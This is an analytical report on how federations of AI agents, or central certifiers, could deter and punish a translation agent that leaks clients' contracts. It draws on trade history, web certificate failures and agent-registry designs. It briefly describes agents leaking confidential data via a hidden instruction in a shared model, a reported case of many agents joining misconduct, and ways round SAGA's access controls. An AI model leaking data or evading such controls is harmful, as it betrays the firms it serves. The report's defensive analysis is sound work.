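Suppose Y leaks another member's contract and then offers X a cheap translation. X may be tempted to accept and leave the boycott to others. If enough members do this, Y keeps most of its trade.

But X also has a selfish reason to refuse Y. Suppose Y used to trade equally with 20 members and the other 19 now refuse it. Y's future trade with X is worth only 0.95, so Y would profit from selling X's next contract for 10. An honest translator that works for all 20 members has trade worth 19 to lose, so X is safer with that translator.

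This reasoning depends on what X expects the other members to do. If X thinks they will forgive Y, then Y has almost as much to lose as anyone else, and X may as well deal with Y. Either a boycott or general forgiveness can therefore last as long as members expect it to. Published rules can help because each member can learn from them what to expect from the rest.

Customers with little to lose from a leak have less reason to join in punishing Y. A restaurant, for example, can safely send Y its menus. If such customers provide more than about 47 per cent of Y's trade and stay with Y, it gains more from the leak than it loses.

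The economic historian Avner Greif made a similar argument about the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants in the eleventh-century Mediterranean. They sent goods to agents overseas, who could easily have kept the proceeds. *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (1993) argues that the traders controlled their agents by forming a coalition. Members hired agents from within the group, and all of them refused to hire an agent who had cheated any one of them. Greif reports that around 1055, traders as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with an agent in Jerusalem who was accused of embezzlement. They dealt with him again after he had compensated the victim.

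Edwards and Ogilvie (2012) rejected this account in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*. They argued that the traders used courts and went into business with outsiders, and that none of Greif's examples showed a coalition at work. In *The Maghribi Traders: A Reappraisal?* (2012), Greif replied that they had misread the sources and relied on unrepresentative legal cases, many of which didn't involve overseas agents. He also used quantitative evidence from the documents to argue that the traders didn't rely on the law to control their agents.

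If Edwards and Ogilvie are right, the traders' boycotts may have worked because courts backed them. Even if Greif is right, the case supports only boycotts within a close community whose members valued each other's business. Firm Y may find customers outside the federation. If it could replace half its lost trade there, it would lose 9.5 from complete expulsion, which is not enough to deter the leak.

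Language models may also prefer to leave punishment to somebody else. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents discussed what rules their simulated society should have. Across 30 runs, they never proposed that agents pay to punish each other, but in about half of the runs they proposed penalties for an overseer or the simulation software to carry out. This is limited evidence about federations, because these agents had an overseer to turn to, and because members of a federation can punish by refusing a deal, which is different from paying to harm someone.

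A federation shouldn't penalise members for joining a boycott, whatever their reasons. In the model in *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026), cooperation was highest when an institution punished only defectors. When it punished only the members who rewarded or punished others, cooperation was no higher than with no institution.

### Penalties that grow with the offence

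A federation that expelled members for every fault would lose many honest ones. Elinor Ostrom, in *Governing the Commons* (1990), studied communities that had shared pastures, forests or irrigation water for generations. In those that lasted, a first offence usually brought a small penalty, and penalties rose with the seriousness and number of offences. In some Japanese villages, a rule-breaker might have to give sake to the guard who caught him, while the worst offenders risked banishment. Ostrom argued that even a small penalty assures members that others aren't getting away with breaking the rules.

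Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, adapts these graduated sanctions to agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. Applied to translation, the ladder could look like this:

| Step | What happens to B | Possible offence |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The federation notes the offence and tells firm Y | A late delivery |
| Rate limit | Members send B at most five jobs a day | Repeated late deliveries |
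| Suspension | B gets no confidential work for 15 rounds | Passing on a job without permission |
| Expulsion | Members refuse all contact | Selling a contract |

In a federation with no enforcer, expulsion consists of many separate decisions to cut off contact, which social networks call defederation.

If the ladder always began with a warning, Y could leak once without a penalty. Johnson avoids this by weighting violations by severity, so a serious one moves an agent further up the ladder. Mild penalties are enough for small offences. If members always notice a shortcut that saves Y 0.5 and suspend Y for one round, Y loses 0.95 from the suspension, which is more than it saved.

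AULA can also restrict an agent before excluding it fully. Software attached to the agent checks each action against the agent's contracts and can narrow the agent's authority if its behaviour starts to drift. The contracts can set notice periods, remedy periods and damages. If the agent loses all its authority, its credentials and those of its subordinate agents become invalid, and the counterparties' software rejects them. Long notice periods are risky after a leak, because B could sell more documents while Y is supposedly fixing the problem. Narrowing B's authority at once would limit this.

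### Deposits and proofs of misconduct

Forfeiting a deposit takes effect at once, while a boycott depends on many members acting over a long time. Firm Y can't recover the money by changing its name, and it loses the deposit whether or not other members hear of the leak or refuse to deal with the firm.

As in the earlier example, the total penalty must exceed €50,000 when members notice only one leak in five. Losing all its future trade costs Y €19,000, so the deposit has to exceed €31,000. If Y can return quickly under another name, the deposit has to cover nearly all of the €50,000. At 5 per cent interest, tying up €31,000 costs an honest Y €1,550 a year.

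Leaks can take years to come to light, as Statoil's did, so Y might have to wait that long after its last job to get its deposit back. If the accuser receives all of a forfeited deposit, it has €31,000 to gain from inventing a leak, but if nobody receives the money, a victim has little reason to prove a real one. A reasonable compromise is to compensate the victim for its actual loss and no more.

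Somebody has to decide whether a member forfeits its deposit. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes forfeited deposits and suspended payments as penalties, with a "Judicial DAO" to settle disputes. A DAO is an organisation that usually makes decisions through votes recorded on a blockchain. The paper comes from the NetX Foundation, whose system has its own token. Ruan acknowledges that more work is needed on when members would accept such rulings as legitimate.

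Some offences can be proved from the offender's own signatures, without a judge. Suppose Y signed an authorisation for B to accept liability of up to €10,000, and B then signed a contract accepting €50,000. Anyone can verify both signatures, compare the amounts and see that B exceeded its authority. Ethereum uses a similar method against validators, the computers that confirm its transactions. If a validator signs two conflicting votes, other participants can submit both signatures, and the software takes part of the validator's deposit.

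Kroehl describes software that checks an agent's proposed action against the limits its operator signed, and produces a verdict that anyone can recompute. The paper's main proposal, the Combined Evidence Protocol, is aimed at whoever runs a marketplace or consortium. It is supposed to let members verify that the owner followed its own admission rules. In its current form, the check combines five conditions:

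- 31 days have passed since the thresholds were published, without a valid veto.
- Enough qualified operators rely on the arrangement (101 in the full version).
- They belong to enough independent clusters (four in the full version).
- No operator holds more than 10 per cent of the voting weight.
- No cluster holds more than a fixed share, about a third.

These conditions measure how many independent operators have adopted the arrangement. They don't test whether a particular admission or expulsion followed the rules, so Y would need other evidence to show that its expulsion broke them. The check also doesn't prove that Y leaked anything. B signs nothing when it sends a contract to a rival, so recomputable proofs can't show that kind of leak, which is the offence firm X fears most.

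The evidence for these proposals is thin:

| Proposal | Main penalty | What its author or authors report |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson | Warning, rate limit, suspension, ban | Simulations with 100 agents, in which no agent ever received even the lowest sanction |
| Kroehl | A violation record that follows the operator | A live registry with dozens of agents, a demonstration of the five-condition check on a test network, and no test against attackers |
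| Blycha and colleagues | Narrower authority, loss of authority, damages | A simulation under way, with no results yet |
| Ruan | Forfeited deposit, suspended payments | A worked example of the design |

In Johnson's simulations, removing the sanctions changed nothing. The reputation system may have reduced the influence of bad agents before they reached the first sanction, or the thresholds may have been too lenient. Johnson therefore treats the sanctions as untested.

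### False accusations and appeals

Honest jobs greatly outnumber leaks, so even at a low rate, false accusations can outnumber true ones. Suppose 2 per cent of 10,000 jobs end in a leak, and the victims notice and report one leak in five. That produces 40 true accusations. If 1 per cent of the honest jobs also lead to an accusation, there are 98 false ones, and a federation that expelled every accused member would usually expel an innocent one.

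False accusations also weaken deterrence, because Y gains less by staying honest if it may be punished anyway. Deterrence depends on how much leaking raises Y's risk of expulsion. If a leak brings expulsion 60 per cent of the time and an honest Y is never expelled, leaking carries an expected loss of 11.4, which is enough to deter Y. If an honest Y also faces a 10 per cent risk of expulsion, leaking adds only 50 percentage points to the risk and 9.5 to the expected loss, so it becomes profitable again.

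Firm X could even fake the evidence by publishing the marked copy it sent to B and blaming Y. *Asymmetric Fingerprinting* (Pfitzmann and Schunter, 1996) describes a procedure that prevents the sender from framing an innocent recipient, because the recipient obtains a marked copy that the sender never sees. If that copy turns up elsewhere and the mark has survived any paraphrasing, the sender can identify the recipient and prove it to others.

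Fees and fines can discourage weak complaints. In the simulated market of *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), an agent pays 1 to file a complaint. If the complaint succeeds, the offender pays 5 and the victim receives 3. If it is false or invalid, the filer pays another 2. The filer therefore gains 2 from a successful complaint and loses 3 on a failed one, so it profits on average only if the chance of success is above 60 per cent. This discourages made-up complaints, but also complaints from honest victims with poor evidence. A competitor that would gain another 4 from the target's punishment profits on average if the chance of success is above one in three.

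When two agents' records of the same deal disagree, AULA records the mismatch against both operators, so a dishonest operator could damage an honest one by submitting a false record. Patterns across many deals would help show who is at fault. If one operator has mismatches with 50 others, and each of those has a mismatch only with that operator, the fault probably lies with that operator.

An appeal gives the accused a chance to correct errors. Johnson's procedure for disputed content could serve as a model. In it, new reviewers replace the original ones, more of them must take part, and anyone who files a frivolous dispute loses reputation. In urgent cases, such as leaked personal data, a reviewer can hide the content before the full review. A federation could similarly suspend B from confidential work while it hears Y's appeal. The last resort in Johnson's design is a human administrator.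 In a federation without one, an appeal panel can only advise, and each member decides for itself whether to take Y back.

### Agents that forget and agents that err alike

A warning may have no effect on an agent that starts every job with an empty memory. Johnson therefore has the system enforce its sanctions directly, and lets agents and operators look up their current status. Even if B can't learn from a penalty, its operator, Firm Y, still can, so penalties have to deter the operator.

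Sanctions can also contain the damage when an operator doesn't respond. If a fault makes B ruin one job in 50, it ruins two a day when it handles 100 jobs a day. Limiting B to five jobs a day reduces that to about one every ten days.

Johnson treats broken agents differently from malicious ones. Random errors suggest a fault and lead to quarantine, which doesn't count as an offence, while errors that consistently favour one outcome suggest intent. A dishonest operator could add random errors to make its agent look broken, so the quarantine has a time limit. An agent that its operator hasn't repaired by then faces the ordinary sanctions.

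A federation finds it harder to judge an accusation when its members run the same language model. Suppose five agents vote on whether Y leaked a contract, and each is right 90 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in about 0.9 per cent of cases. If all five run the same model and always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong in 10 per cent, no better than a single agent.

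Hiding the votes until everyone has voted prevents agents from copying each other. In Johnson's simulations, removing this protection lowered the share of accepted entries that were good by more than eight percentage points. But secret votes don't help if the agents reach the same wrong answer separately. A federation could require judges to run models from different developers, which Johnson doesn't, but it would need attestation or an audit to check what each judge runs.

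Members that share a model may also commit the same offence. If 60 per cent of members use a popular model and one hidden instruction makes every agent on it leak confidential information, the other members would lose most of their trading partners by refusing to deal with them. The August 2026 report by METR, which evaluates AI systems, on the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face describes many agents joining in the same misconduct, but those agents shared an operator, so the report is weak evidence about agents of independent firms. When a shared model is at fault, limiting its use for confidential work until the developer fixes it would make more sense than expelling every operator that uses it.

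## Central certification and its record

Under central certification, one body or a short fixed list of bodies decides who counts as trustworthy. Such a body could do much of what is difficult in a federation that has no one to enforce its rules.

Central certification can spread the cost of checking. At *p* = 0.9, firm X should pay at most €1,800 for a perfect check of B before sending its contract. A thorough audit of firm Y might cost €20,000, so X would never order one. If 50 customers rely on the same audit, the cost is €400 each.

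A central certifier can also make an identity hard to replace by inspecting company records and turning away the owners of a firm it has expelled. Douceur's argument about Sybil identities makes an exception for systems in which a logically central authority vouches for identities.

When Y leaks a contract, the certifier withdraws one certificate, and every agent that checks the certifier's list stops dealing with Y. This includes restaurants' agents, which have little reason to join a boycott on their own. If the certifier was careless, X knows whom to sue. A certifier that guaranteed part of X's loss would also lower the probability that A needs.

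The web has relied on central certification since the 1990s, and its record shows how much of this works in practice.

### How web certificates work

A browser that connects to a bank needs to know that the public key it receives belongs to the bank's site. Chromium's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) explains that a certificate binds a domain name to a public key. A certificate authority (CA) signs the certificate, and the browser checks it through a chain:

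1. The browser maker ships a list of root certificates, called a root store. Each one contains a CA's public key.
2. The CA keeps the matching private key offline. It uses this key only to sign intermediate certificates, whose keys do the daily work.
3. The bank asks the CA for a certificate. The CA tests whether the bank controls the domain, for example by asking it to publish a random code there.
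4. The CA signs a certificate that contains the domain name, the site's public key and an expiry date.
5. The browser follows the signatures from the site certificate up to a root on its list. It also checks the name and the date, and makes the site prove that it holds the private key.

Browser makers therefore decide which CAs are trusted. According to Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026), users may see a warning page if neither Chrome nor their own settings recognise the CA behind a certificate. Websites thus have little reason to buy certificates from a CA that Chrome rejects. From September 2027, Chrome will accept at most two active roots from each CA. To comply, DigiCert, one of the largest CAs, scheduled a move of all its brands to newer roots for November 2026.

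Almost any CA on the list can certify almost any domain, so the system is about as secure as its weakest member. If 100 independent CAs each have a 0.1 per cent chance of a serious break-in in a given year, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent.

### DigiNotar and Symantec

DigiNotar was a small Dutch certificate authority that also served the Dutch government. An intruder entered its network in June 2011 and began issuing false certificates on 10 July, including one for Google's main domain. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it found, but it missed the Google one and did not warn the browser makers.

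Somebody then used the Google certificate to intercept the traffic of Gmail users in Iran. In late August, one of these users asked on a Google help forum why Chrome was showing him a warning. Chrome had a built-in list of the keys for Google's own sites, so it rejected the certificate that other browsers accepted. On 29 August, the main browser makers announced that they would stop trusting DigiNotar. This was 50 days after the first false certificate was issued and 41 days after DigiNotar had noticed the intrusion.

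The security firm Fox-IT later counted at least 531 false certificates and found about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran, that had encountered the false Google certificate. DigiNotar had passed its audits before the attack. It went bankrupt on 20 September 2011, so anyone who wanted compensation had to claim it in the bankruptcy. The removal also hurt honest customers. Dutch public services depended on DigiNotar's certificates, and Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands to give the government time to replace them.

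Symantec was much harder to remove. In September 2015, Google discovered that Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com without Google's permission. Symantec said it was a test and fired the employees responsible. After an outside researcher found more improper certificates, Google's engineers said in March 2017 that Symantec had failed to supervise partners who had issued at least 30,000 certificates. Symantec replied that only 127 of them were improper and that no consumers had been harmed.

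Chrome stopped accepting Symantec's older certificates in April 2018 and the rest in October 2018, 19 months after Google's announcement and 37 months after the first discovery. By then, Symantec had sold the business to DigiCert. The delay was partly justified because nobody had shown that attackers were using the certificates. But Symantec had also issued about 30 per cent of all valid certificates in early 2015, and removing it overnight would have broken a large part of the web. The threat of removal is therefore weakest against the certifiers that the most websites rely on.

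A more recent removal was faster. On 30 May 2025, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting two CAs by default, Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* cites a rule that a CA must bring Chrome's users more value than risk. Google Chrome's *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* explains that Chrome 139 and later versions still accept the two CAs' certificates if a public log recorded them by 31 July 2025, two months after the announcement. Customers could therefore keep their existing certificates until they expired, but they needed another CA for any new certificate that Chrome would trust by default.

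### Certificate Transparency

Certificate Transparency is a system of certificate logs that anyone can read. Google's engineers designed it after the DigiNotar attack, and the IETF published it in 2013. A certificate authority (CA) submits each new certificate to several logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate, usually within 24 hours. Chrome has required these timestamps for all new certificates from publicly trusted CAs since April 2018.

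A log's operator could try to remove an embarrassing entry. To make this detectable, the log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on until a single hash is left, which it signs. Any change to an old entry changes the final hash. With this structure, about 30 hashes are enough to prove that a log of a billion certificates contains a particular one. The operator could still show different versions of the log to different people, so observers need to compare the final hashes they receive.

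If browsers had required timestamps from the logs in 2011, the DigiNotar intruder would have had to publish the false Google certificate for browsers to accept it, and Google could have found it within about a day. The logs would not have prevented the break-in itself.

Certificate logs reveal unauthorized certificates only if someone checks them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public service run by the internet company Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. The certificates were in the logs, but Cloudflare didn't notice them until September 2025. Microsoft's software trusted Fina at the time, while Chrome and Firefox did not.

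The timestamps also make it easier to expel a CA. Without them, a CA facing removal could backdate new certificates to before the deadline. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, found in 2016 that the CA WoSign had backdated certificates to avoid an earlier deadline. A CA can't backdate a log's timestamp unless the log's operator helps. Chrome could therefore reject Netlock's new certificates without breaking the sites that held old ones.

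### Convergence, or choosing one's own certifiers

In August 2011, just before the DigiNotar attack became public, the security researcher Moxie Marlinspike released Convergence, a Firefox add-on designed to let users replace their CAs. Users chose a set of "notaries", servers in different parts of the internet. When the browser received a site's certificate, it checked whether the notaries had received the same one. A false certificate that only people in Iran received would have failed this test. Users could immediately drop a notary they no longer trusted without losing access to any site.

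To protect privacy, the browser could send its query through one notary to another, which hid the site from the first notary and the user's identity from the second. The method could not detect an attacker so close to a site that every notary received the false certificate.

Adam Langley, who worked on Chrome's security, explained in September 2011 why Google would not build Convergence into the browser. He expected almost all users to keep the default settings, so Google would in effect choose the notaries and would have to keep them running. Convergence never became part of a major browser, and its development stopped.

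Langley's objection may be weaker for agents. Like the PGP web of trust, Convergence asked ordinary people to make choices that few wanted to make, but a firm with 1,000 agents needs to choose its notaries only once. Small firms would probably still copy a default list.

### Certifying conduct

A web certificate is not evidence of how a site behaves. A firm that sells its customers' documents can still get a valid certificate for its own domain, and the certificate authority will have made no mistake in issuing it. Privacy seals were meant to certify conduct as well. The best known came from TRUSTe, which let approved sites display its logo.

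Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared TRUSTe's member list with ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested websites automatically. The software gave each web form its own email address and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware. The sample covered about half a million popular sites:

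| | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnline privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnline privacy seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

The TRUSTe seal appeared on 0.17 per cent of trustworthy sites and 0.38 per cent of untrustworthy ones, so its presence multiplied the odds that a site was trustworthy by about 0.45. If a seal for translators performed as badly, seeing it on B would cut A's odds that B is trustworthy from 9 to 1 to about 4 to 1.

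Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, in which the worst candidates are the most eager to apply. Dishonest sites gain more from a seal because visitors have more reason to doubt them. Adverse selection does no harm if the certifier rejects dishonest applicants, but TRUSTe relied mainly on sites' descriptions of themselves. It also charged sites up to $7,999 a year, so it lost revenue with every rejection. TRUSTe concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 required a member to change anything.

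Visitors should eventually learn to ignore such a seal. Edelman suggests that they learn slowly, so early members with good reputations make the seal valuable to less trustworthy sites that join later. TRUSTe's old member lists fit this explanation. SiteAdvisor later rated none of the 28 sites certified by January 1998 untrustworthy, compared with 1.8 per cent of members in January 2000 and 3.4 per cent in January 2006.

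BBBOnline, a rival run by the Better Business Bureau, examined its applicants more closely, and only 1 per cent of its sites were untrustworthy. A seal with that record would raise A's odds from 9 to 1 to about 22 to 1, still short of 25 to 1. But this result depends on three bad sites, and it isn't statistically significant in Edelman's regressions. Among sites with forms or downloads, the BBBOnline seal has a negative coefficient in his table, although he writes that the favourable result holds there. The closer examination also made approval slow. BBBOnline had issued only 631 privacy seals when it closed the programme to new applicants.

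The TRUSTe finding is stronger but also has limits. SiteAdvisor measured junk mail and unwanted software, which TRUSTe's rules hardly covered, so a site could follow every rule and still fail. Complex sites can also fail automated tests in more ways, although TRUSTe's disadvantage weakened but remained when Edelman compared only sites with forms or downloads. The gap is smaller for TRUSTe's whole member list, at 3.4 per cent against 2.5 per cent for other sites, than for popular members, at 5.4 per cent. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. The finding also does not show that the seal made any site worse.

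TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study. It said it turned down 12 per cent of applicants and required changes from all the others before certifying them. It also said that one of the four bad members Edelman had named had never held a seal and was listed because of a database error. Two others had left the programme, and a TRUSTe employee credited Edelman with prompting removals.

The US consumer protection regulator approved a settlement over its allegation that, between 2006 and 2013, TRUSTe skipped more than 1,000 of the annual checks it had promised (FTC, 2015). Liability to users could not replace such checks, because TRUSTe's terms forbade users to rely on its certifications and BBBOnline disclaimed liability for its listings.

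### A registry for agent names

Several designs would give agents a centre of their own. Huang, Narajala and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Name Service (ANS)*, propose a directory modelled on the one that translates web domains into network addresses. Under this scheme, B might be called

`a2a://b.ContractTranslation.FirmY.v4.2`

The name contains the protocol, the agent, its main ability, its provider and its version. To register B, firm Y sends these details and B's public key to a registration authority. The authority checks who Y is and whether the application meets the registry's rules, then asks a CA to issue a certificate. B must renew its registration periodically, and the CA can revoke the certificate if Y loses B's private key.

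Agent A can search for an ability instead of a particular agent. The service looks up matching entries, verifies the certificate and signature, and returns an address. This would let A find B, a problem A2A leaves open. But the registration authority may not have tested how well B translates, and the design doesn't require it to find out whether B leaks documents. The version number in the name, like the one on an A2A card, is only Y's claim.

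### SAGA and its Provider

Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *SAGA*, go further and put a central service, the Provider, in charge of who may contact whom. If A wants to reach B, the procedure is as follows:

1. Firm Y's user proves to an outside identity service that he is human, then registers B with the Provider. He uploads a batch of one-time keys and a contact policy, which might allow each agent at firm X ten keys.
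2. A asks the Provider for B. If the policy allows it, the Provider sends B's details and one key, and deducts it from A's allowance.
3. A presents the key to B. The two agents compute a shared secret, and B uses it to encrypt an access token with an expiry time and a maximum number of requests.
4. A and B communicate directly until the token runs out. A then has to ask the Provider for another key.

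The number of requests per token, *Q*, determines how much work this adds. For *m* requests, the extra time is

(round trip to the Provider + 7 milliseconds) × *m*/*Q*, with *m*/*Q* rounded up

If the round trip takes 150 milliseconds and *Q* is 10, then 100 requests take an extra 1.57 seconds, or about 16 milliseconds each. Raising *Q* to 50 reduces this to about 3 milliseconds each, but someone who takes over A can then make up to 50 requests before needing a new key.

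The delay SAGA adds hardly matters, because language models take far longer to do the tasks themselves. Syros and colleagues tested three tasks, assuming one agent in Asia, one in Europe and the Provider on the US west coast. SAGA added 0.165 seconds to each, which was about 0.6 per cent of the time needed to prepare an expense report, 0.3 per cent of the time to schedule a meeting and 0.05 per cent of the time to write a blog post.

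The team also tried eight attacks. SAGA blocked seven, including stolen tokens and contact from agents that the policy excluded. In the eighth, a malicious agent had a valid token, and SAGA could only limit how long it had access. Firm X worries about exactly this kind of agent, which passes every check and then misbehaves. SAGA's policy protects the agent that receives a request, so it controls who can contact B but doesn't stop B from leaking A's contract. Other users can block B from contacting them but can't deactivate it.

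A contact policy with a wildcard also lets a user get more keys by registering more agents. The Provider counts keys separately for each agent, so if a rule gives ten keys to every agent at a firm, a user there who registers 100 agents can get 1,000 keys. Checking that the user is human doesn't prevent this.

SAGA's security depends on the Provider following the protocol, though the Provider may still try to learn from the data it handles. It doesn't carry the agents' messages, but it learns who asks to contact whom. A dishonest Provider could ignore a policy and hand out keys to anyone. The design uses a separate CA to certify users' keys, which should make it harder for the Provider to invent identities, but in the test version the CA was part of the Provider.

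*MAGIQ* (Avizheh, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) proposes a successor that links every message to the user behind it and should withstand attacks by quantum computers. It also assumes a Provider that may infer who deals with whom, but doesn't analyse how much the Provider could learn.

### China's national standard

In June 2026, China's standards agency presented GB/Z 185-2026, a seven-part standard for connecting agents. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) describes how it works. A registration provider verifies an agent, opens an account for it, and issues credentials and a unique identity code. The provider can later suspend or revoke the registration. Agents must authenticate each other before they interact. Other central services help them find each other and route their messages.

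Lin and Zhang (2026) report in *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection* that officials at a July conference issued more than 2,000 codes to agents in key industries. This number is small and doesn't show how many of these agents use the codes to deal with strangers.

The standard is only guidance for now. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026), written for European companies, reports that the agency plans to make the rules on identity codes mandatory after pilot tests. Every agent operating in China might then need a code. If so, a registration provider could prevent an agent from operating legally by refusing it a code, whereas refusal now only withholds a recommendation.

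The centres differ in what they can see, refuse and get wrong:

| Centre | What it can see | What it can refuse | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web CA | Who requests a certificate for which domain | A certificate | Who controls the domain |
| Browser maker, as keeper of the root store | CAs' audits and incident reports | All of a CA's certificates | Which CAs are reliable |
| Agent Name Service | Registrations, and searches that no local copy answers | Registration, renewal or a search result | Who runs an agent and what it can do |
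| SAGA's Provider | Contact policies and requests for contact | Registration or a new key | Who a user is and whether a policy allows contact |
| China's registration and routing services | Registered agents, and possibly who exchanges messages | A code or continued registration | Who is behind an agent |

### Would more certifiers help?

The usual response to a central certifier that is too powerful, or too close to the firms it certifies, is to have several compete. If one refuses an honest agent or charges too much, the agent can go to another. On the web, competition has largely removed the barrier to certification for small sites. The non-profit Let's Encrypt has issued free certificates since 2015, and its software automatically checks that an applicant controls the domain.

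Competition among certifiers can make certificates of conduct less informative. Suppose a certifier passes 95 per cent of honest agents and 20 per cent of leaky ones. A pass raises A's odds that B is honest from 9 to 1 to about 43 to 1, which is enough for the contract. Now suppose firm Y can apply to five such certifiers, whose mistakes are independent. A leaky agent then has a 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent, chance of at least one pass, and an honest agent is almost certain to get one. If B shows A one certificate and doesn't disclose its refusals, A's odds rise only to about 13 to 1.

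A could instead ask for certificates from two particular certifiers. Only 4 per cent of leaky agents would pass both, but about 10 per cent of honest ones would fail at least one. Y would also have to pay twice, which is harder for a small firm.

Public logs could help if they recorded applications as well as certificates, because A could then see the four refusals. Certificate Transparency doesn't need to record applications, since a domain's owner can recognise a false certificate on sight. But nobody can tell from a log of certificates that a translators' association has wrongly certified a leaky agent. To show that, the log would have to include the test results, and even these would help little if the test was poor. Such a log would also reveal which agents a firm runs and when it replaces them.

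Audits did not prevent the DigiNotar attack. Auditors mostly check whether a certifier has written procedures and follows them. An auditor would test a conduct certifier better by building agents that leak, submitting them for certification, and publishing how many passed. This would give A the pass rate it needs to interpret a certificate, as long as someone other than the certifier chose and paid the auditor.

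The web's central list has worked better than TRUSTe's seal partly because CAs answer to browser makers, whose users suffer when a certificate is false. CAs sell certificates to the sites they check, as TRUSTe did, but browser makers can remove them. They removed DigiNotar and Symantec even though this caused trouble for honest sites. This arrangement has its own conflict of interest, since Google runs a CA that competes with those it can exclude from Chrome. Large buyers of agents' services could play the browser makers' role, because they bear the losses when a certifier is careless.

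These remedies do little about surveillance. SAGA's Provider needs information about who wants to contact whom to apply the policy. Larger tokens reduce how often it receives this information, but it still receives it for every first contact. Splitting the job among several Providers would give each one less of this information. Syros and colleagues say SAGA could support this, but nobody has yet designed the protocol the Providers would use to work together.

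A single Provider is also a single point of failure, although SAGA limits the effect of an outage by letting agents with valid tokens continue without it. If the Provider goes offline for an hour, A can still finish a job that needs eight more requests when its token allows ten, but A can't approach a new translator until the Provider returns.

Small operators fare worst where certification requires human judgement. A TRUSTe seal cost up to $7,999 a year, which would have been the income from about eight jobs for a translator that charges about $1,000 a job, but a negligible expense for a large firm. A certifier could charge by turnover, but it would then earn least from small applicants, which take as much work to examine as large ones. It could also waive the examination for small firms and limit their certificates to low-stakes jobs, such as translating menus rather than contracts.

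## Decentralised enforcement in practice

Like central certification, refusal by independent members has been used in practice, on social networks and in email, and researchers have also studied it in experiments. Suppose firm Y has leaked a contract and some members of its federation refuse to deal with it. For the refusal to work, Y must lose enough reach to make the leak unprofitable, which in the earlier example meant losing about 53 per cent of its future trade. Leaks should also become rarer or hurt fewer firms, and few innocent parties should lose contact along with Y. Finally, the members that refuse must be able to absorb the lost business and working hours.

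### Gab's isolation on Mastodon

Mastodon is free software for running a social network similar to X. Anyone can set up a server and write its rules, and the servers exchange posts through a common protocol. These servers and others that run compatible programs, such as Pleroma, form a network called the Fediverse. Administrators can delete posts and suspend accounts only on their own servers. If users of another server harass their users, they can complain to its administrator, filter its posts, or defederate, which means cutting off all exchange with that server.

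In 2019, administrators had to decide what to do about Gab, a social network popular with the American far right. Google and Apple had banned Gab's app from their stores. Rochko (2019) wrote in *Gab switches to Mastodon's code* that Gab adopted Mastodon's software to get around the ban, because any existing Mastodon app could then open Gab. Eugen Rochko, Mastodon's founder, opposed Gab, but the software's licence lets anyone use the code if they publish their changes. Gab completed the move on 4 July, according to the Free Speech Project's *Google blocks social-media app Gab from Play Store, citing hate speech*.

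Techdirt's *Gab, Mastodon And The Challenges Of Content Moderation* (2019) quotes Rochko as saying that every administrator he knew had already blocked Gab. Several developers also stopped their Mastodon apps from logging in to Gab or showing its content, which reduced the app access Gab had joined Mastodon to get.

Gab lost much of its potential audience on other servers, but it kept its own users and continued to operate. It didn't depend on other servers for hosting or payments. A large member can survive expulsion because most of its activity is internal. Rochko's remark is not a count of servers, and nobody seems to have measured how much reach Gab lost.

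Gab was also an easy case because administrators already knew what it was and few had anything to gain by staying connected to it. Firm Y is a harder case because it leaks in secret and sells cheap translations that other members want.

### The measured effect of defederation

Colglazier, TeBlunthuis and Shaw (2024), in *The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity*, studied more ordinary cases. Their software checked Fediverse servers' published blocklists every day and recorded when a new server appeared. For each block, they studied accounts on either server that had replied to someone on the other in the previous 91 days. They paired each account with one that was unaffected by any block and had a similar number of posts, replies and contacts with other servers.

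Finally, the team compared how the two groups changed over the 91 days before and after the block, a method called difference-in-differences. If everyone posts less in summer, both groups decline equally and the seasonal effect cancels out. The final sample covered 214 blocks from 2021 and 2022:

| | Accounts on blocked servers | Accounts on blocking servers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of accounts (and servers) | 258 (71) | 150 (52) |
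| Median posts in the week before and after | 18.5 and 13 | 17 and 13 |
| The same for their matched accounts | 20.5 and 20.5 | 15 and 13 |
| Estimated effect on posting | −21% | −8% |
| 95% interval for that effect | −31% to −11% | −22% to +7% |
| Detectable effect on toxicity | None | None |

Blocked accounts clearly posted less. Colglazier and colleagues conclude that the blocking servers lost no activity, but their sample is too small to establish this. The interval around their estimate includes a drop of up to 22 per cent, about as large as the drop among blocked accounts.

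To measure toxicity, the team used software that estimates how likely a post is to drive people out of a discussion. The scores hardly changed on either side. One likely reason is that users of a blocked server usually get no notice or explanation of the block. Defederation protected the blocking server's users from unwanted posts, but there is no sign that it improved anyone's behaviour. A federation of firms could do better by telling a blocked operator what it did wrong.

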